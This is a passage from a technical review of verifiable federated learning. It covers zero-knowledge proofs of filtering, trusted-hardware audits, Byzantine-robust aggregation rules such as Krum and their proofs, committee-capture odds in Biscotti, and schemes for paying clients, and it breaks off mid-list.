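The protocol that Lesaignoux and colleagues posted in September 2026 also proves that the coordinator applied a filter against poisoning. Each client scales its update to length 1 and converts it to whole numbers, since decimals take a lot of computation to handle in a proof. The client publishes a signed commitment to every number in the scaled update and another to the update's original length. These commitments go on a bulletin board where nobody can change or delete anything, and Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest using a blockchain as the board. The client also sends the scaled numbers to the coordinator.

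The coordinator adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction, r. It then measures each update's cosine similarity to r, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It keeps the updates whose similarity reaches a threshold T, restores their original lengths and averages them.

Calculating the similarity involves a division and a square root, which are awkward to prove. Lesaignoux and colleagues avoid both by squaring the condition. A scaled update u passes if

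(r · u)² ≥ T² · |r|² and r · u ≥ 0

r · u is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |r| is the length of r. Suppose A, B and C now train a model with two parameters, and an attacker, D, sends A's update with its signs reversed. With T = 0.6, the reference direction is (1.4, 1.4), |r|² is 3.92, and the first condition requires (r · u)² to be at least 1.41.

| Client | Scaled update | r · u | (r · u)² | Square large enough? | r · u ≥ 0? | Result |
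|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.40 | 1.96 | yes | yes | keep |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.96 | 3.84 | yes | yes | keep |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.96 | 3.84 | yes | yes | keep |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1.40 | 1.96 | yes | no | reject |

Squaring removes the minus sign, so only the second condition catches D.

For each client, the coordinator commits to a hidden 1 or 0, meaning keep or reject. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that:

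- each r · u follows from the committed updates
- each hidden 1 or 0 matches the two conditions
- the new model is the average of exactly the updates marked 1

The commitments to the 1s and 0s add up to a commitment to the number of updates kept, which is three here. The coordinator can therefore prove that it divided by the right number without revealing that number. Verifiers collect all the validly signed submissions for the round and check that the proofs cover every one, so the coordinator can't leave a client out without verifiers noticing.

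### What the proofs leave out

Lesaignoux and colleagues prove that a cheating coordinator has only a negligible chance of getting a false result accepted, and that the public record reveals nothing about individual updates beyond what the new model reveals. Both results assume that the cryptography is secure, that each client can submit only once per round, and that the bulletin board gives everyone the same final list of submissions. In the basic version, the coordinator checks that the scaled updates have length 1, so it could collude with a client that broke this rule. Each client can add its own proof to prevent this, though this takes extra work.

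The theorem covers the filter and the average, but it doesn't show that a client trained at all or that its data were genuine. The filter checks only an update's direction. Apart from the range that the arithmetic allows, the proofs don't seem to limit an update's original length, so a client could dominate the average with an enormous update in an accepted direction.

Hiding the rejections makes it harder for attackers to learn how close they came to the threshold, but it also keeps honest clients from learning that the filter rejected them. A hospital with unusual patients could take part for months without knowing that its updates never counted. In AuditFL, the hospital could see the rejections on the ledger.

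Proving that a client trained correctly is much harder than proving that an average was computed correctly. The proof has to cover an enormous number of additions and multiplications, plus operations that are hard to express in those terms. Rizzini and colleagues find evidence of correct aggregation in 10 of the 13 systems they examine, but evidence that clients followed the stated training procedure in only 6. Their examples of systems that prove all of training cryptographically include Federify and one with a small neural network, and they call both models toys. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed another method for proving training in federated learning.

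Some "proofs of training" establish less than the name suggests. *VerifBFL* (2025) puts proofs of training and aggregation on a ledger, but Rizzini and colleagues point out that its proof of training only shows that the client's model reaches a certain accuracy. In ZK-HybridFL, a client commits to its model and to some of its own examples that it held back from training, then proves how large the model's error is on them. A client that swaps the labels on all its examples, including those it held back, can still get a low error and a valid proof, so the proof doesn't support Taherpour and Wang's conclusion that only correctly trained updates can influence the ledger.

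*End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) addresses the origin of the data. A trusted source signs the data, and the client proves, without revealing the data, that it trained on signed data. If a scanner signed its images, for example, a client couldn't invent images, but the signatures wouldn't show that a doctor had labelled them correctly.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read the program's data or interfere with it. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. *Voltran* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) moves the aggregation off the ledger and into such an environment, because ledgers lack the computing power for large models and don't keep them confidential enough. *Robust blockchain-based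 federated learning* (Akram, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) uses the Secret Network, a ledger whose smart contracts run inside trusted hardware. The paper's contract can apply robust aggregation rules such as Krum or the median without revealing individual updates.

This protection depends on secrets in the processor staying hidden, but attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted hardware through side channels, which are indirect signals such as the timing of memory accesses. In some designs, a stolen key would let an attacker sign false attestations. Guo and colleagues' "exclave" therefore guarantees only that a program ran without interference, and its owner may read everything inside. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security chip.

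In ExclaveFL, clients and the coordinator run training, the addition of privacy noise, aggregation and the model update each in an exclave. After each step, the chip signs a record containing hashes of the inputs, the program and the outputs. An auditor connects the records by matching the output hash of one step to the input hash of the next. If a client skips the noise, the link runs directly from training to aggregation. If the coordinator leaves out a client, the link from that client is missing. If a client changes its dataset between rounds, the dataset's hash changes. The auditor can detect all three violations without seeing the data.

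ExclaveFL has no ledger and stores its records in an ordinary storage service. Nobody has to trust that service, because the signatures reveal any change and a withheld record leaves a gap. Rizzini and colleagues review ExclaveFL under the name VerifiableFL and rate it as the only one of the 13 systems they reviewed that fully covers data, training and aggregation.

Guo and colleagues don't try to detect data poisoned before training began, however, and they exclude attackers who physically extract keys from the chip. Exclaves also need changes to AMD's proprietary firmware, so the prototype imitates exclaves on existing processors, with slightly weaker guarantees. Rizzini and colleagues object that, with any such hardware, someone still has to review the program to confirm that it does what it should. They add that checking an attestation depends on the manufacturer's services and certificates,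 which complicates audits years later.

### Auditing against privacy

An auditor can check a plain sum without seeing the individual updates, because the commitments to those updates can be combined into a commitment to their sum. This doesn't work for most robust aggregation rules, which depend on more than the sum. In the first example, A, B and C sent +0.40, +0.20 and −0.10, which add up to 0.50 and have a median of 0.20. The updates +0.25, +0.25 and 0.00 also add up to 0.50, but their median is 0.25. To check a median or repeat Krum, an auditor needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

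AuditFL gives priority to auditing, which requires that the auditor can fetch and read every update. Balla and Lalis say that a task could add secure aggregation, but their example scoring rule tests each update separately, which the coordinator couldn't do if it saw only masked updates. Adding secure aggregation would therefore require a different way to score clients and filter out poisoned updates.

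Commitments alone solve the problem only for sums, which is why Biscotti also needs verifiers who see the noisy updates.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a filter was applied correctly, but in the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues they hide the updates only from the public, not from the coordinator. ACORN, another system in the survey by Rizzini and colleagues, hides the updates from the coordinator too. Each client masks its update and proves that it did so correctly and that the hidden numbers are within agreed limits. This can stop a client from submitting +40 where the limit is 1, but each proof covers only one update, so it can't show that an update is unusual compared with the others. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite systems that make such comparisons on encrypted or split updates, but these take a lot of computation and rarely guard against a coordinator that falsifies the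 result.

Trusted hardware can compare all the updates privately, as in Akram and colleagues' design, but a side channel could expose them. An exclave protects the computation better but doesn't hide anything from its owner, so in ExclaveFL the coordinator sees the updates and clients rely on the noise they add for privacy. As in Biscotti, that noise makes poisoned updates harder to detect.

The table compares six designs on the three questions. Those with a ledger depend on honest participants holding the majority that the ledger needs to keep its record intact.

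| Design | What the ledger holds | Who combines the updates | Is the record intact? | Did the parties compute as stated? | Was the contribution honest and useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade-FL | all accepted updates and the models | the nodes | yes | Average: anyone can repeat it. Training: unknown. | The update did well on public test data. |
| AuditFL | identifiers, deposits, scores | coordinator | yes, but the files are elsewhere | Average: anyone with the files can repeat it. Training: unknown. | The coordinator gave it a score, which others can check if the test data are public. |
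| Biscotti | models, totals, commitments | committee | yes | Sum: anyone can check it. Filter and training: unknown. | Most of the verifiers signed it. |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | commitments and proofs | coordinator | yes | Filter and average: proved. Training: unknown. | Kept updates point in a similar direction to the rest. |
| VerifBFL | proofs | aggregator, off chain | yes | Average: proved. Training: accuracy only. | The model reached a stated accuracy. |
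| ExclaveFL | no ledger | coordinator, in an exclave | changes and gaps are visible | Training, noise and average: the hardware signs each step. | Unknown if someone poisoned the data beforehand. |

### When the files disappear

Replaying an AuditFL task with N clients and R rounds takes 1 + R × (N + 1) files. With three clients and 12 rounds, that is 49 files: the starting model, 36 updates and 12 new models. If a new model is missing, an auditor can rebuild it from the previous model and that round's updates, then check the result against the hash on the ledger. Nobody can rebuild a lost update, and without it the auditor can't check the sum for that round. The auditor can still check later rounds because each one starts from a recorded model.

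Balla and Lalis assume reliable storage, but it has to keep files available only during the round in question. They mention IPFS, a peer-to-peer file network, as one option. But a file stays on IPFS only as long as some machine keeps a copy, and AuditFL doesn't pay anyone to do so. Once the round closes, clients can reclaim their deposits whether or not their files survive. A coordinator that cheated, or a client that sent a poisoned update, would benefit if the files disappeared.

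In one stress test by Balla and Lalis, up to half the updates were unavailable before aggregation. The coordinator skipped the missing ones and the rounds still finished. They didn't test the loss of files after aggregation, which would prevent an audit.

Proof-based designs depend less on stored model updates. A smart contract that checks a proof during the round leaves a lasting record that the proof was valid, so later readers don't need the updates. In the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues, anyone can recheck the proofs as long as the bulletin board remains available. But if the ledger holds only a model's hash, someone still has to keep the model. ExclaveFL's auditor depends on the storage service for every signed record, and Guo and colleagues concede that an attacker can prevent an audit by blocking access to the evidence. The auditor can see that a record is missing but can't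 tell whether someone withheld it or a disk failed.

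## Proofs about poisoned updates and dishonest committees

Most of the designs described so far rely on a filter to keep poisoned updates out of the model. Since 2017, researchers have been proving limits on the damage attackers can do when such filters are used, mostly for systems with a trusted server and no ledger. These limits hold if there are few enough attackers and the honest clients have similar data. In Biscotti, a small committee runs the filter, so attackers can also get past it by winning most of the committee's seats.

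### How Krum chooses

Suppose four honest clients send updates of 3, 4, 5 and 7 for a model's only parameter. Their average is 4.75, but a fifth client can make the average of all five 100 by sending 481. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove that one attacker who knows the other updates can force any result from a weighted sum in which every client has a fixed, nonzero weight.

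Two attackers working together can defeat the obvious repair, which is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others. If the honest updates are 3, 4 and 5, one attacker sends 1,000 and the other sends 253, which is the average of all five numbers. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the rule picks 253. Examining every group of updates large enough to be the honest one and choosing the tightest would be safer, but the number of groups grows exponentially.

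Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, is a compromise. Write n for the number of updates and f for the number of attackers the rule should withstand. Each update i gets a score:

score(i) = Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ|², summed over the n − f − 2 updates j that are closest to i

Krum returns the update with the lowest score and breaks ties by client number. Very distant updates don't affect the other updates' scores because they aren't among those updates' nearest neighbours.

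This example adds a poisoned update of 40 to the same four honest updates. With n = 5 and f = 1, each update has two neighbours.

| Update | Nearest two | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 + 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 and 3 | 1 + 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 and 4 | 4 + 9 | 13 |
| 40 | 7 and 5 | 1,089 + 1,225 | 2,314 |

Krum returns 4, whereas the plain average is 11.8. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it uses more of the honest clients' work. If it keeps four updates, it drops the 40 and returns 4.75, the average of the honest updates.

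Krum requires 2f + 2 < n. An update has n − f − 2 neighbours, and at most f of them can come from attackers, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. The condition makes that number at least one. Without it, an attacker's update could have only other attackers' updates as neighbours. Suppose that two of the five clients are attackers and both send 40, while the others send 3, 4 and 5. With f = 2, each update has only one neighbour. The attackers' updates are identical and score 0, the honest ones score 1, and Krum returns 40.

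An attacker can also send an update close to the honest ones. If the fifth client sends 2 instead of 40, its score is 5, while the honest 7 still scores 13. Multi-Krum now drops the 7 and keeps the 2, and the average falls from 4.75 to 3.5. The theorems allow poisoned updates to get through and limit how far they can move the result. Shayan and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that Multi-Krum is guaranteed to filter out f malicious updates when 2f + 2 < n.

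### What the 2017 proof covers

Blanchard and colleagues assume that every honest update is an independent random estimate of the same true gradient g. Let d be the number of parameters and σ the standard deviation in each, so that an honest update typically lies √d·σ away from g. They prove that if 2f + 2 < n and

η · √d · σ < |g|, where η² = 2 · (n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)),

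then Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the right direction. The angle between the average output and g is at most α, where sin α = η·√d·σ / |g|. A second result concerns the whole training run. With suitable step sizes and a smooth enough error function, the model eventually reaches a region where the gradient is small, which means that the error has almost stopped changing.

The proof holds even when Krum picks an attacker's update. That update must have scored at least as well as every honest one. Each honest update has f + 1 others outside its neighbourhood, at least one of them honest, so all its neighbours are at least as close to it as that honest update is. The distances between honest updates therefore limit the winning score, so the winner can't be far from the honest group.

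This proof covers attackers who cooperate and know the rule and every honest update. Its assumptions about everyone else are more restrictive. The server must be reliable, the rounds must be synchronised, and honest clients must draw their examples from the same source. They must also send unbiased estimates of the gradient, which clients generally don't do when they make several passes over their data, as in federated averaging.

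The condition on noise is the hardest to meet. In the example with five updates, η is about 4.2 and the honest updates have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Their product, 6.3, exceeds the honest average of 4.75, so the theorem wouldn't apply even in that example. Clients can reduce σ by using more examples per update, but halving it takes four times as many. Near the end of training, the gradient shrinks and the condition fails anyway, so attackers can exploit the noise.

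Biscotti is far outside these limits. Its verifiers sample 70 updates and set f to 33, which makes η about 201. To meet the condition, the honest updates would have to differ from the true gradient by less than 1/201 of its length. But the verifiers see masked updates. For the 7,850-parameter model and batches of 10 examples, Biscotti's formula makes the mask from a single noiser about 70 times longer than the longest gradient that the training rule allows. Shayan and colleagues still found that the filter worked at this noise level in their tests, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The evidence for Biscotti's resistance to poisoning therefore comes from experiments, not from this theorem.

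### A later proof for Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues also analyse a version of Multi-Krum that picks one update, removes it, recomputes the scores and repeats. Their proof for picking m updates this way requires 2f + 2 < n − m, so with 70 updates and f = 33, m could only be 1. Biscotti instead computes the scores once and takes the 37 updates with the best scores. Blanchard and colleagues mention this shortcut but leave its proof open.

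Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. They divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the variance of the honest updates. The rule's robustness coefficient, κ*, is the largest ratio that any set of updates can produce. In the example where the attacker sent 2, the output was 1.25 from the honest average and the honest variance was about 2.19, so the ratio is 1.56 / 2.19, or 0.71.

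No rule can have a κ* below f / (n − 2f). For Multi-Krum with 70 updates, f = 33 and 37 kept, that minimum is 8.25, and the theorem's upper bound is about 54. The worst-case distance between the result and the honest average is therefore roughly three to seven times that of a typical honest update. Bareilles and colleagues compare each update with one more neighbour than Biscotti does, so their theorem covers a slightly different rule. With that change, it requires only n > 2f.

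Their result fills a gap in the theory of a rule that is still in use. Flower, a software framework for federated learning, offers both Krum and Multi-Krum with the original n − f − 2 neighbours in its *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*. But κ* measures the error relative to how much honest clients differ, so if they differ a lot, the error can be large even when κ* is small.

### An unusual client can look like an attacker

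Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, give a simple example of the problem. Suppose three hospitals each estimate some quantity perfectly from their own patients and report −2, 0 and 2, but one is lying and nobody knows which. The honest average is −1 if the third is lying and +1 if the first is. The reports are the same in both cases, so any fixed rule for combining them must give the same answer, which is wrong by at least 1 in at least one case.

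Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a similar result for training. Let δ be the share of attackers, and let ζ² be an upper bound on the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. The gradient is zero at the best model, but for any training method there are cases in which the final model's squared gradient norm is at least a constant times δζ², no matter how many rounds training runs.

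A ledger doesn't help either, because an attacker can behave in every round exactly as an honest client with unusual data would. The complete history and any proof of correct training would then look the same in both cases. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as a trusted test set or evidence of where the data came from.

Filters can fail without any attacker. Suppose five honest clients send −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1. The average is −0.2, but the median and Krum with f = 1 both return −1. Multi-Krum, set to keep four updates, drops one +1 and returns −0.5. Karimireddy and colleagues exploit this weakness in an attack they call mimic, in which attackers copy one honest client's update. No filter can recognise the copies as malicious, since the original is honest, but they make the model learn too much from that client and too little from the others. Biscotti hides the updates,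 which makes copying harder, but an attacker could get a similar effect by training many identities on the same honest dataset.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and filters the averages. Groups of two halve the variance, but one attacker can spoil a whole group, so the share of bad inputs may double. Their proof covers Krum with bucketing only when fewer than a quarter of the clients are attackers. With the geometric median, the limit is half, but if 30% are attackers, as Shayan and colleagues assume, the bucketing formula gives groups of one, which means no bucketing.

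### How much difference is too much

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found that differences between clients also reduce the number of attackers that any method can withstand. They describe the differences with two numbers, G and B:

average of |∇Lᵢ − ∇L|² ≤ G² + B² · |∇L|²

Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient on honest client i's data and ∇L is the average over all honest clients. G covers the disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, where ∇L is zero. B covers the disagreement that grows as the model moves away from that point. They prove that no method can guarantee a useful result unless

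f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

and that, even below this limit, the error can be at least

(1 / 8μ) · G² · f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ measures how sharply the error rises around the best model.

The limit on the share of attackers is the familiar half when B = 0, a third when B² = 1 and a quarter when B² = 2. Biscotti assumes up to 30% attackers, which no filter can handle once B² reaches 4/3. The minimum error grows even before the limit is reached. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, the last fraction in the formula is 0.75 when B = 0 and 3 when B² = 1, so a moderate difference between clients quadruples the minimum error. The proof again uses two scenarios that look identical, in which either of two groups of f clients could be the attackers. Allouah and colleagues also saw several filters fail when more than a quarter of clients were attackers, in a test where each client had only one kind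 of digit.

Better rules can't do much about this. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent with a good robust rule already comes within a constant factor of the minimum error if there are few enough attackers. Current work still has to assume some limit on the differences. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), for example, uses the same G and B. Nobody can measure G and B reliably from the updates without knowing which clients are honest.

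The minimum error disappears if a model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once, because G is then zero. Honest updates then shrink together as training finishes, so an attacker's stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the optimum in this case, which they consider typical of modern neural networks. The proof still requires B to be small, especially if there are many attackers. Biscotti's models had at most 7,850 parameters in the 2018 tests, so it isn't obvious that they are flexible enough.

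Proofs of correct training can reduce the harm from poisoned updates but not eliminate it, because they still allow attackers to train correctly on corrupted data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that this attack does less harm to a model's performance on new examples than sending arbitrary updates, which the proofs would prevent.

### Biscotti's sample of 70

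Shayan and colleagues allow for 30 attackers among their default 100 peers. Verifiers filter the first 70 updates they receive, so if the attackers are fast, all 30 of their updates may be in the sample. Krum's condition then requires more than 2 · 30 + 2 = 62 updates. A sample of 70 meets this condition with up to 33 attackers, so Biscotti sets f to 33. With a sample of 50, the limit would be 23, which fast attackers could exceed. Shayan and colleagues chose 70 after testing different sample sizes.

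A sample that just meets the condition still allows large errors. With f = 33 and 70 updates, the minimum κ* is 8.25. If the verifiers waited for all 94 training peers and set f to 30, the minimum would be 30 / 34, or about 0.9, but one silent peer could then delay the round until the time limit.

Larger committees make the sample harder to fill, because their members don't submit updates. With 26 verifiers and 26 aggregators, only 48 of 100 peers would be left to train, but the condition requires 63. A network with committees of that size would need roughly 135 peers, even if every training peer responded in time. Shayan and colleagues used 200 when they tested them.

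### The odds of a captured committee

An attacker who holds a majority of the verifier committee can approve any update without having to fool the filter. Biscotti draws its committees by stake, so if attackers hold a share s of the stake, Shayan and colleagues estimate the chance that they win a majority of k seats as

p = Σᵢ C(k, i) · sⁱ · (1 − s)^(k − i), summed over every i greater than k / 2

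C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i seats out of k. If dishonest participants hold 30% of the stake, they win exactly two of three seats with probability 3 · 0.3² · 0.7 = 0.189 and all three with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Biscotti's default committee of three would therefore have a dishonest majority with probability 0.216, or in more than one round in five.

Shayan and colleagues recommend 26 members, which lowers the chance of a captured committee to about 0.0094 per round. They wanted it below 0.01 because their training runs last 100 rounds. Over 100 rounds, though, the chance of at least one captured committee is 1 − (1 − 0.0094)¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

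| Attackers' share of stake | Majority of 3 seats | Majority of 26 seats | At least one captured committee of 26 in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.104 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 30% | 0.216 | 0.009 | 61% |
| 40% | 0.352 | 0.108 | almost certain |

These figures are upper limits for a given stake because the formula lets the same peer win several seats, which Biscotti doesn't allow. If 200 peers with equal stakes include 60 attackers, the chance that the attackers hold a majority of 26 seats, each held by a different peer, is about 0.006, and the chance of at least one bad round in 100 is about 43%. But the calculation assumes that nobody can influence the lottery and that the attackers' stake stays the same. The table shows how much a growing stake would matter. By the same formula, the committee would need about 74 members to keep the risk over 100 rounds below 1% if attackers hold 30%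 of the stake.

Biscotti adds up the approved updates without limiting their size, so a committee controlled by attackers could approve an enormous update and move the model's parameters almost anywhere in a single round. Honest peers may repair the damage in later rounds, and Shayan and colleagues saw training recover with committees of three. But anyone who stops training just after a bad round, or doesn't notice a planted backdoor, gets the poisoned model.

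The aggregators' committee is more exposed because half of its members are enough to reconstruct a peer's private update. Attackers with 30% of the stake have about a 2.5% chance per round of holding at least 13 of 26 seats. Over 100 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 92%, and later honest rounds can't undo a leak.

### Two honest majorities

The ledger relies on an honest majority of computing power, stake or votes, while a filter like Krum needs most of the updates in each sample to be honest. The people who run the ledger and the people who submit updates can be entirely different groups. In AuditFL, the machines that run an Ethereum-type ledger take no part in the training, so their stake, however large, protects the record but doesn't make any client more honest.

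If the ledger loses its honest majority while the clients are honest, the updates may be good, but attackers can replace old entries, keep clients' submissions off the ledger or reverse payments. An auditor who replays a round from the rewritten record may find that everything matches, so evidence of the tampering would have to come from people who kept copies of the earlier blocks.

If the filter loses its honest majority but the ledger stays secure, the ledger keeps an accurate and permanent record of how the model was poisoned. This record helps only once somebody notices the damage. If the design stores every update, the operators can then remove the suspicious ones and recompute that round, though they have to repeat the training that followed. Biscotti records only totals and commitments, so its operators would have to return to an earlier block and retrain from there.

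The ledger may work normally when 30% of participants are attackers, but no filter can guarantee a useful model in that case if clients' data differ enough that B² exceeds 4/3.

In Biscotti, poisoned updates can also lead to dishonest committees, because accepted updates earn stake, which gives attackers who get past the filter more influence over the next committees. Honest peers with unusual data lose influence when the filter rejects their updates, which makes it easier for attackers to pass 30% of the stake. AuditFL avoids this feedback loop because a client's score doesn't affect who runs the ledger.

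## Theory of paying for honest contributions

In AuditFL, a client's score determines how much it earns. A smart contract can make that payment automatically without checking whether the work had any value. A short sample contract in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) pays one ether, Ethereum's currency, for every update hash that nobody has submitted before. The contract has no access to the updates themselves, so anyone could make up hashes and collect ether until the money ran out.

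Paying for contributions therefore requires a measure that is hard to fake. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe several fakes that take little computation. A free-rider can return the model it has just received, add a little noise to it first, or submit the difference between the last two models, which looks like an update. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes the real benefit of training from the metrics available for rewards and audits. Clients who want money will optimize for the metrics rather than the real benefit.

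### Measures of contribution

The easiest measure of a client's contribution is the number of examples it claims to have used. The payer has to trust the client, or the hardware maker if a protected processor certifies the number, as in BlockFL. Even an accurate count doesn't measure the quality of the examples.

Leave-one-out measures a client's usefulness directly, by testing the model on held-out data with and without that client's update. Let v(S) be the gain in accuracy from combining the updates of the clients in S. Client i's contribution is then v(everyone) − v(everyone except i).

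Suppose that hospitals A and B have nearly identical patients and hospital C has different ones.

| Updates included | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| A, B, or both | 6 |
| C alone | 3 |
| C with A, B, or both | 12 |

Without A, the gain is still 12 because B supplies the same information, so A's contribution is zero. B's is zero for the same reason. C's contribution is 12 − 6 = 6. A and B are paid nothing, although the gain would drop from 12 to 3 if both left.

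The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, deals with such overlaps. It adds the clients one at a time, credits each with the gain at the moment it joins, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1 / n!) · Σ [v(clients before i, plus i) − v(clients before i)], summed over all n! orders

| Order | A's credit | B's credit | C's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
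| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

The averages add up to 12, so the rule divides exactly the gain the clients produced together. Identical clients get equal credit, and a client that never improves anything gets none.

This fairness applies to identities, though, and one person can have several. If A registers a second time and submits the same update again, there are three interchangeable clients and C. C's value rises to 5.25, and the other three get 2.25 each. A now receives 4.5 instead of 3.5, entirely at B's expense.

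The number of tests can also grow quickly with the number of clients. Leave-one-out needs one test per client plus one for the full model. The exact Shapley value needs a test for every possible group of clients, which means 8 tests for 3 clients, 1,024 for 10, about a million for 20 and roughly 10³⁰ for 100. People usually estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of the orders in which clients could join. They avoid retraining by building each test model from updates that clients have already sent.

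With either method, somebody must choose the test data and run the tests honestly. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) counts this need for a central authority as a drawback of both. The tester must also see the individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

### FedCoin's miners

*FedCoin* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) has a blockchain's miners calculate clients' Shapley values instead of solving Bitcoin's puzzle. Each miner draws random orders of the clients, tests the models and keeps a running average of each client's credit. Miners broadcast their averages and the number of orders they have tried, and everyone combines the averages, giving more weight to miners that report more orders. A miner whose averages are close enough to the combined ones writes the next block. It receives a fee and the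 clients' money, which it divides among the clients with positive values in proportion to those values. In one suggested split, clients get 70% of what the model's buyer pays, miners 20% and the server 10%.

In a test with 100 clients, the winning miner needed about 2,500 orders at the strictest settings. Each order requires testing 100 models, so the winner ran about 250,000 model tests for one payout, and the other miners did similar work.

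FedCoin still has a server that collects the updates and passes them to the miners, and the server could leave one out. Liu and colleagues write that the server uses secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, but the miners need those updates to calculate the scores. Liu and colleagues also compare FedCoin's security to Bitcoin's and say that it withstands collusion by up to half the miners. The published algorithms don't seem to support this, because no step checks how many orders a miner has tried. One miner could invent scores, claim to have tried a billion orders and pull the combined average towards its own figures.

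In the test, each client held images of between one and ten different digits. The measure gave negative values to clients with five or fewer, so they received no pay although they had trained honestly. A hospital that treats only a few diseases could go unpaid for the same reason.

### Scoring each update alone

Balla and Lalis suggest a much cheaper score for AuditFL:

score = max(0, Δ) · w

Δ is how much the update, applied alone, improves the previous model on the coordinator's validation data, and w is the client's number of examples, up to a cap. This takes one test per client. But if hospitals A and B have the same patients, each gets full credit for the same improvement, whereas leave-one-out gave them no credit and Shapley split the credit between them.

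The payer must trust the coordinator to choose suitable data and report the results honestly. If clients supply their own example counts, they can also exaggerate them up to the cap. If the data are public, auditors can check the scores, but clients can also train on the data, as in Blade-FL.

### Deposits and forfeits

Payment for good work can be combined with a penalty for bad work. Suppose that honest training costs a client c, the reward is R and the client has put down a deposit D. An honest client ends up with R − c. A cheat saves c, but with probability p someone catches it and it loses both the reward and the deposit. Its expected result is R − p(R + D), so cheating pays only if

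c > p · (R + D)

With c = 2, R = 5 and D = 10, cheating is more profitable than honest work if the chance of detection is below 2/15, or about 13%. If the chance is only 1%, the deposit has to be at least 195 to deter cheating, and if it is zero, no deposit is large enough.

Large deposits hurt honest clients when detection makes mistakes. Let q be the probability that the system wrongly penalises an honest client. Cheating is then more profitable than honest work if c > (p − q)(R + D), so if the system penalises honest clients as often as cheats, no deposit can deter cheating. With a deposit of 195, honest clients lose money on average once q exceeds 1.5%, and those with unusual data have the most reason to stay away.

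The ledger can hold the deposit and enforce its forfeiture, but it provides the detection probability p only when the offence leaves evidence on the ledger, as when an AuditFL client reserves a ticket and publishes nothing. Balla and Lalis also note that a ledger could penalise a validator that signs two conflicting messages, because the signatures prove it. Fake training leaves no such evidence. AuditFL returns the deposit for any update in the right format, even random numbers, so a larger deposit wouldn't deter fake training.

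### Splitting and copying in AuditFL

AuditFL divides a round's reward pool R among the included updates according to their scores s:

payⱼ = R · sⱼ^γ / Σᵤ sᵤ^γ

The coordinator chooses the exponent γ, between 1 and 2, when it registers the task. A larger exponent gives more of the pool to the clients with the highest scores. The exponent also affects whether a client gains by using several identities. Suppose the pool is 100, A's update scores 6 and B's scores 4.

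| What A does | A's total pay, γ = 1 | A's total pay, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submits one update scoring 6 | 60 | 69 |
| Splits its work into two updates scoring 3 each | 60 | 53 |
| Submits the same update twice, each scoring 6 | 75 | 82 |

With γ = 1, splitting makes no difference. With γ = 2, A loses 16 points by splitting, because 3² + 3² is only half of 6². Copying is profitable in both cases. Ten copies would earn A about 96 of the 100 points with γ = 2. Each extra copy requires a ticket deposit, but A gets that back too.

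The cap on sample size gives A another reason to split. If the cap is 500 and A has 1,000 examples, one identity gets credit for only 500, but two identities with 500 each could both get full credit. That would put A close to the third row of the table.

A free-rider could also copy another client's update. Updates are already in off-chain storage before the deadline, so a late client could fetch one, change a few digits and submit it as its own. Copies take money from honest clients and skew the model, as in the mimic attack. Balla and Lalis acknowledge that fees, deposits and ticket limits don't guarantee fair rewards when participants use false identities.

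### Paying clients to agree

Peer prediction pays clients according to how their reports match those of others, so nobody has to know the right answers. Economists developed it for situations such as online ratings. Witt and colleagues propose running a version with many tasks on a smart contract, posted in March 2026:

1. Clients register, possibly with a deposit, and train their models.
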